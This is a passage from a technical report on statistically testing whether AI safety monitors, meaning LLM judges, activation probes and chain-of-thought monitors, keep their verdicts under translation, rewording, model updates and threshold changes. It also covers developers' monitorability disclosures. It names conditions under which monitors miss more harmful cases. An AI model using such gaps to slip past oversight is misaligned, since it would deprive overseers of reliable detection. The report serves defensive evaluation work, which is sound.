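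The noise floor and the test must count changes in the same way. Zhou and colleagues scored each original reply three times and called a judge unstable on a reply if the three verdicts weren't identical. DeepSeek's chat model was unstable on 4.8% of replies. When one verdict out of three differs, two of the three pairs disagree, so any two scorings would disagree on about 3.2% of replies. The first verdict would be correct in about half of those, so chance should flip about 1.6% of this judge's verdicts from right to wrong. No tone-only addition flipped more than 1.7% of its correct verdicts, so the judge is too noisy for this test to show whether tone affects it.

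By the same calculation, chance would flip fewer than 0.2% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, so its 2.1% flip rate is well above the noise. But changing the text can also make a judge noisier. With one tone-only addition, GPT-4o-mini was unstable on 3.3% of replies, up from 0.5%. Zhou and colleagues therefore also scored the altered replies three times and took the majority verdict. The flip rate for that addition fell only from 4.8% to 4.5%, so most of its flips weren't random.

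Probes are much steadier. Shire and Kim ran one unchanged model on two types of graphics processor. The activations matched exactly at only one of 17 layers, but at every layer the probe's false-positive rate stayed within about 0.3% of its original value.

### Counting losses and gains

When a monitor runs twice on identical input, the second run is as likely to miss a case the first caught as to catch one the first missed, because either run could have come first. Noise therefore adds changed verdicts without raising or lowering recall on average. A harmful change produces more newly missed cases than newly caught ones, so a test should count the two separately.

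Suppose a monitor catches 270 of 300 harmful transcripts in English. After translation it loses 12 of these and gains 6 others.

| | Caught in translation | Missed in translation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught in English | 258 | 12 | 270 |
| Missed in English | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 264 | 36 | 300 |

Recall falls from 90% to 88%. The exact McNemar test asks whether a difference of this size could easily be chance. It ignores the 282 transcripts whose verdict didn't change and treats each of the other 18 as a coin toss between loss and gain. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6, in either direction, is

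p = 2 · Σₖ₌₀⁶ C(18, k) / 2¹⁸ ≈ 0.24,

where C(18, k) is the number of ways to choose k transcripts from 18. By the usual standard of 0.05, the difference is not significant.

A small test can miss a large loss in recall, so a non-significant result does not show that a monitor survived translation. If a monitor caught 27 of 30 harmful transcripts in English, then missed 4 of those 27 after translation and caught no new ones, its recall would fall from 90% to 77%, but the drop would not be statistically significant (p = 0.125).

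Recall alone also doesn't show how many individual verdicts changed. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared 1,707 pairs of benchmark results from compressed models and their originals. The typical share of answers that switched between right and wrong was about five times the typical change in accuracy. Accuracy was identical in 145 pairs, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. These were ordinary benchmarks, not monitoring tests, but the same arithmetic applies to recall.

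### Showing that the loss is small enough

To show that a monitor survived, the tester first chooses an equivalence margin, which is the largest loss worth treating as harmless. The test then has to rule out a bigger one. With b losses and c gains among n harmful cases, the change in recall is

d = (c − b)/n = (6 − 12)/300 = −2 points,

and its standard error is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(18 − 0.12) / 300 ≈ 1.41 points.

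The 90% interval is d ± 1.645 · SE, which runs from −4.3 to +0.3 points. It leaves 5% on each side, so checking whether both ends fall inside the margin is equivalent to running two one-sided tests at the 5% level. The monitor passes with a margin of 5 points but not with a margin of 3, because a loss of 4 points is still plausible.

The tester has to set the margin before seeing the results, because the same results can pass under one margin and fail under another. One way to choose the margin is to count how many more harmful cases the monitor would miss. If a system produces 1,000 harmful transcripts a year, a 3-point drop in detection rate means the monitor misses 30 more of them.

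Published claims rarely meet this standard. Singh examined 16 claims from papers, model cards and vendors that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had a numerical margin set in advance.

A difference can also be statistically significant and still harmless. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, reports significant differences for four models on McNemar's test, but they were at most 4.8 points, within the study's 10-point margin. A margin that wide would be hard to defend for a safety monitor.

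### How many harmful cases

The number of cases depends mainly on the margin m and on p_d, the share of verdicts that change in either direction. Singh's formula is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · p_d / m².

In the example, p_d is 18/300, or 6%. The formula then gives about 150 harmful cases for a 5-point margin and 410 for a 3-point margin, assuming the change has no true effect on recall.

Singh describes these as the numbers needed for an 80% chance of passing, which is right if the tester only wants to rule out a loss. To rule out an equally large gain as well, the monitor must pass two tests, each with an 80% chance, and the chance of passing both is only about 60%. Raising that to 80% means replacing 0.842 with 1.282. For most monitors, testing only for a loss is enough, since a gain in recall is welcome as long as false alarms haven't risen too.

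If true recall falls slightly, the test needs more cases, because m in the formula is then the margin minus the true drop in recall.

| Margin | To rule out a loss | To rule out a loss or a gain | To rule out a loss, if recall truly falls by 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 150 | 210 | 230 |
| 3 points | 410 | 570 | 930 |
| 2 points | 930 | 1,280 | 3,700 |

Few developers have 900 real examples of serious misbehaviour. A developer with 150 can support a claim about a 5-point margin but not a smaller one. Harmless cases are easier to collect, but measuring the false-positive rate takes many of them. If a monitor flags ten of 1,000 harmless cases, the observed rate is 1%, but the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 0.5% to 1.8%.

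### Related cases, averages and worst cases

These calculations assume that the cases are independent. If the 300 transcripts were 60 transcripts in five languages each, the monitor might fail on all five versions of a difficult transcript. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, warns that treating repeated samples as independent makes the standard error too small.

A rough correction multiplies the squared standard error by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of versions of each transcript and ρ is the correlation between their changes in verdict. With five versions and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3. The interval in the example would widen to between −6.0 and +2.0 points, and the monitor would no longer pass at 5 points.

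*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the clustered error directly from the paired differences. Weng and colleagues used a bootstrap instead. Bootstrapping the 60 transcripts means drawing 60 at random with replacement, keeping all five versions of each, recomputing the change in recall, and repeating the process thousands of times. The spread of the results gives the interval.

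An average over several transformations can hide one that changes far more verdicts than the others, so an operator who sees only the average won't know which one needs attention. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the three kinds of reworded policy changed an average of 3.5% of verdicts beyond the noise floor. New sentence structure changed 1.2% and new vocabulary 0.6%, while moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed 9.1%.

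The worst result also needs checking, because it is partly due to chance. If ten equally harmless rewrites each flip 3% of verdicts in the long run, and a tester tries each on 200 cases, the worst will typically flip about 5%. The tester should repeat the worst one on new cases before acting on it. Counting a case as flipped when any of its paraphrases flips, as Pinneri and Louizos did, also overstates the flip rate in this way. Significance tests have the same problem. With nine independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is 37%, and Zhou and colleagues used Holm's method, a standard correction, to allow for this.

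To support the claim that it works in each of five languages, a monitor has to pass an equivalence test in every one. The tests need no correction for multiple testing, because the claim fails if any one of them fails. But if each test has an 80% chance of passing and the results are independent, all five pass only about a third of the time, so each language needs more test cases than it would if it were the only one tested.

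### Control transformations

An invariance test should include some changes that ought to alter the verdict, because a monitor that passes everything would otherwise appear invariant. Dev and colleagues' tool rewrites a reply so that the correct label reverses while the topic and structure stay the same. Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, and their four main judges changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe, which shows that the judges were applying the policy.

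Another control is to have the model that translated the cases also paraphrase them in English. If the monitor loses as much recall on the paraphrases as on the translations, the new language probably isn't the main cause of the loss.

### Keeping or resetting the threshold

The first comparison should use the deployed threshold, because users will face it if nobody changes it. The tester should report recall and the false-positive rate at that threshold, then AUC, then recall after adjusting the threshold to restore the original false-positive rate. The tester can use these figures to distinguish a shift in scores from worse ranking, as in the bell-curve example at the start of the report. A monitor that answers only yes or no has no AUC, so the tester can report only its recall and false-positive rate.

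Counting alarms on stored harmless prompts, as described earlier, is a fairly reliable way to check a probe's threshold after a model update. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, Shire and Kim found that this check detected 94% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a rule based on Duan's AUC criteria. The alarm count also correctly left 89% of the other cases unflagged.

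If the false-positive rate has changed by no more than chance would explain, the operator can keep the old threshold. Resetting it adds error, because a threshold set for a 1% rate on 1,000 prompts depends on about the ten highest scores, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. If the rate has clearly changed, the operator should reset the threshold and measure recall again, since a reset restores only the false-positive rate. If AUC has also fallen, the probe needs realigning or retraining.

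Resetting a threshold also depends on having the right harmless text. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated set of instructions. At those thresholds, one detector that reads a model's activations flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model.

Unlabelled live traffic is more realistic, but its mix of harmful and harmless prompts can change. Shire and Kim simulated an operator who sets the new threshold to flag the same share of traffic as before. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5%, harmful prompts took up most of the alarms the threshold allowed. Recall on one dataset was between 21% and 23%, and the false-positive rate fell to less than a third of its target. Setting the threshold on a sample of recent traffic that people have confirmed to be harmless avoids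 this problem.

A monitor can use a separate threshold for a text-side change only if the system can detect the change. Software can detect that a message is in Swahili and apply a Swahili threshold, but it can't detect that a user has worded a familiar request unusually, so a single threshold has to work for every wording.

### When to retest

Duan recommends re-testing probes after any fine-tuning, including fine-tuning with small adapters, and spot-checking them after quantization. Other events can also change a monitor's verdicts.

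| Event | What to test |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, or a new version of the monitored model | Every probe on labelled cases; text monitors on newly written and labelled output |
| Quantization of the monitored model | False alarms on stored harmless prompts, plus a small labelled sample |
| New chat format or default system prompt | The same as for quantization |
| Shorter reasoning | Chain-of-thought monitors on new reasoning |
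| New language, document type or group of users | Harmful and harmless examples of the new text |
| New version, provider or precision of the monitor itself | The noise floor, then the full stored test set |
| New wording of the monitor's policy | The full stored test set |

An update to a model's weights can come with a new input format, even when nobody planned to test the effect of format. One of Shire and Kim's updates turned a base model that read plain text into one that read formatted chat messages. The probe then flagged safe but alarming-sounding prompts about ten times as often, and Shire and Kim couldn't tell how much of the increase came from the format.

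Rewriting a policy can change which monitor is best. GPT-5.4-mini was the steadiest of Weng and colleagues' four main judges under one safety policy and the least steady under another.

The operator should store the test cases along with every score and verdict, because the old monitor may not be available later. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro as judges, but the cloud service withdrew the older one during the study. If there are too many probes to test at once, Duan's failure predictor can help decide which to test first.

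### What developers report

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. It proposes that developers report five things: outside access to the reasoning and details of the model's architecture, how readable the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how much harmful behaviour monitors miss, and how much it helps to read the reasoning. All three companies publish some results on how well their monitors detect harmful behaviour, but they use different tests.

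None of the five examines whether a monitor gives the same verdict after its input is reworded or translated. The closest is a paraphrase test for faithfulness, which rewords a model's reasoning and checks whether the model then does worse at its task. This can reveal information hidden in the exact wording, but it tests the model instead of the monitor.

AI companies retest monitoring when they release new models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. Such a comparison tests invariance to a model update only if the monitor and the test cases stayed the same.

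Davies and Bearman's review covers only chain-of-thought monitoring, not probes or output classifiers, and the companies may run tests that they don't publish. Davies and Bearman ask developers to disclose any important differences between the monitoring system they evaluated and the one they use. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether published detection rates apply to the monitor in use.
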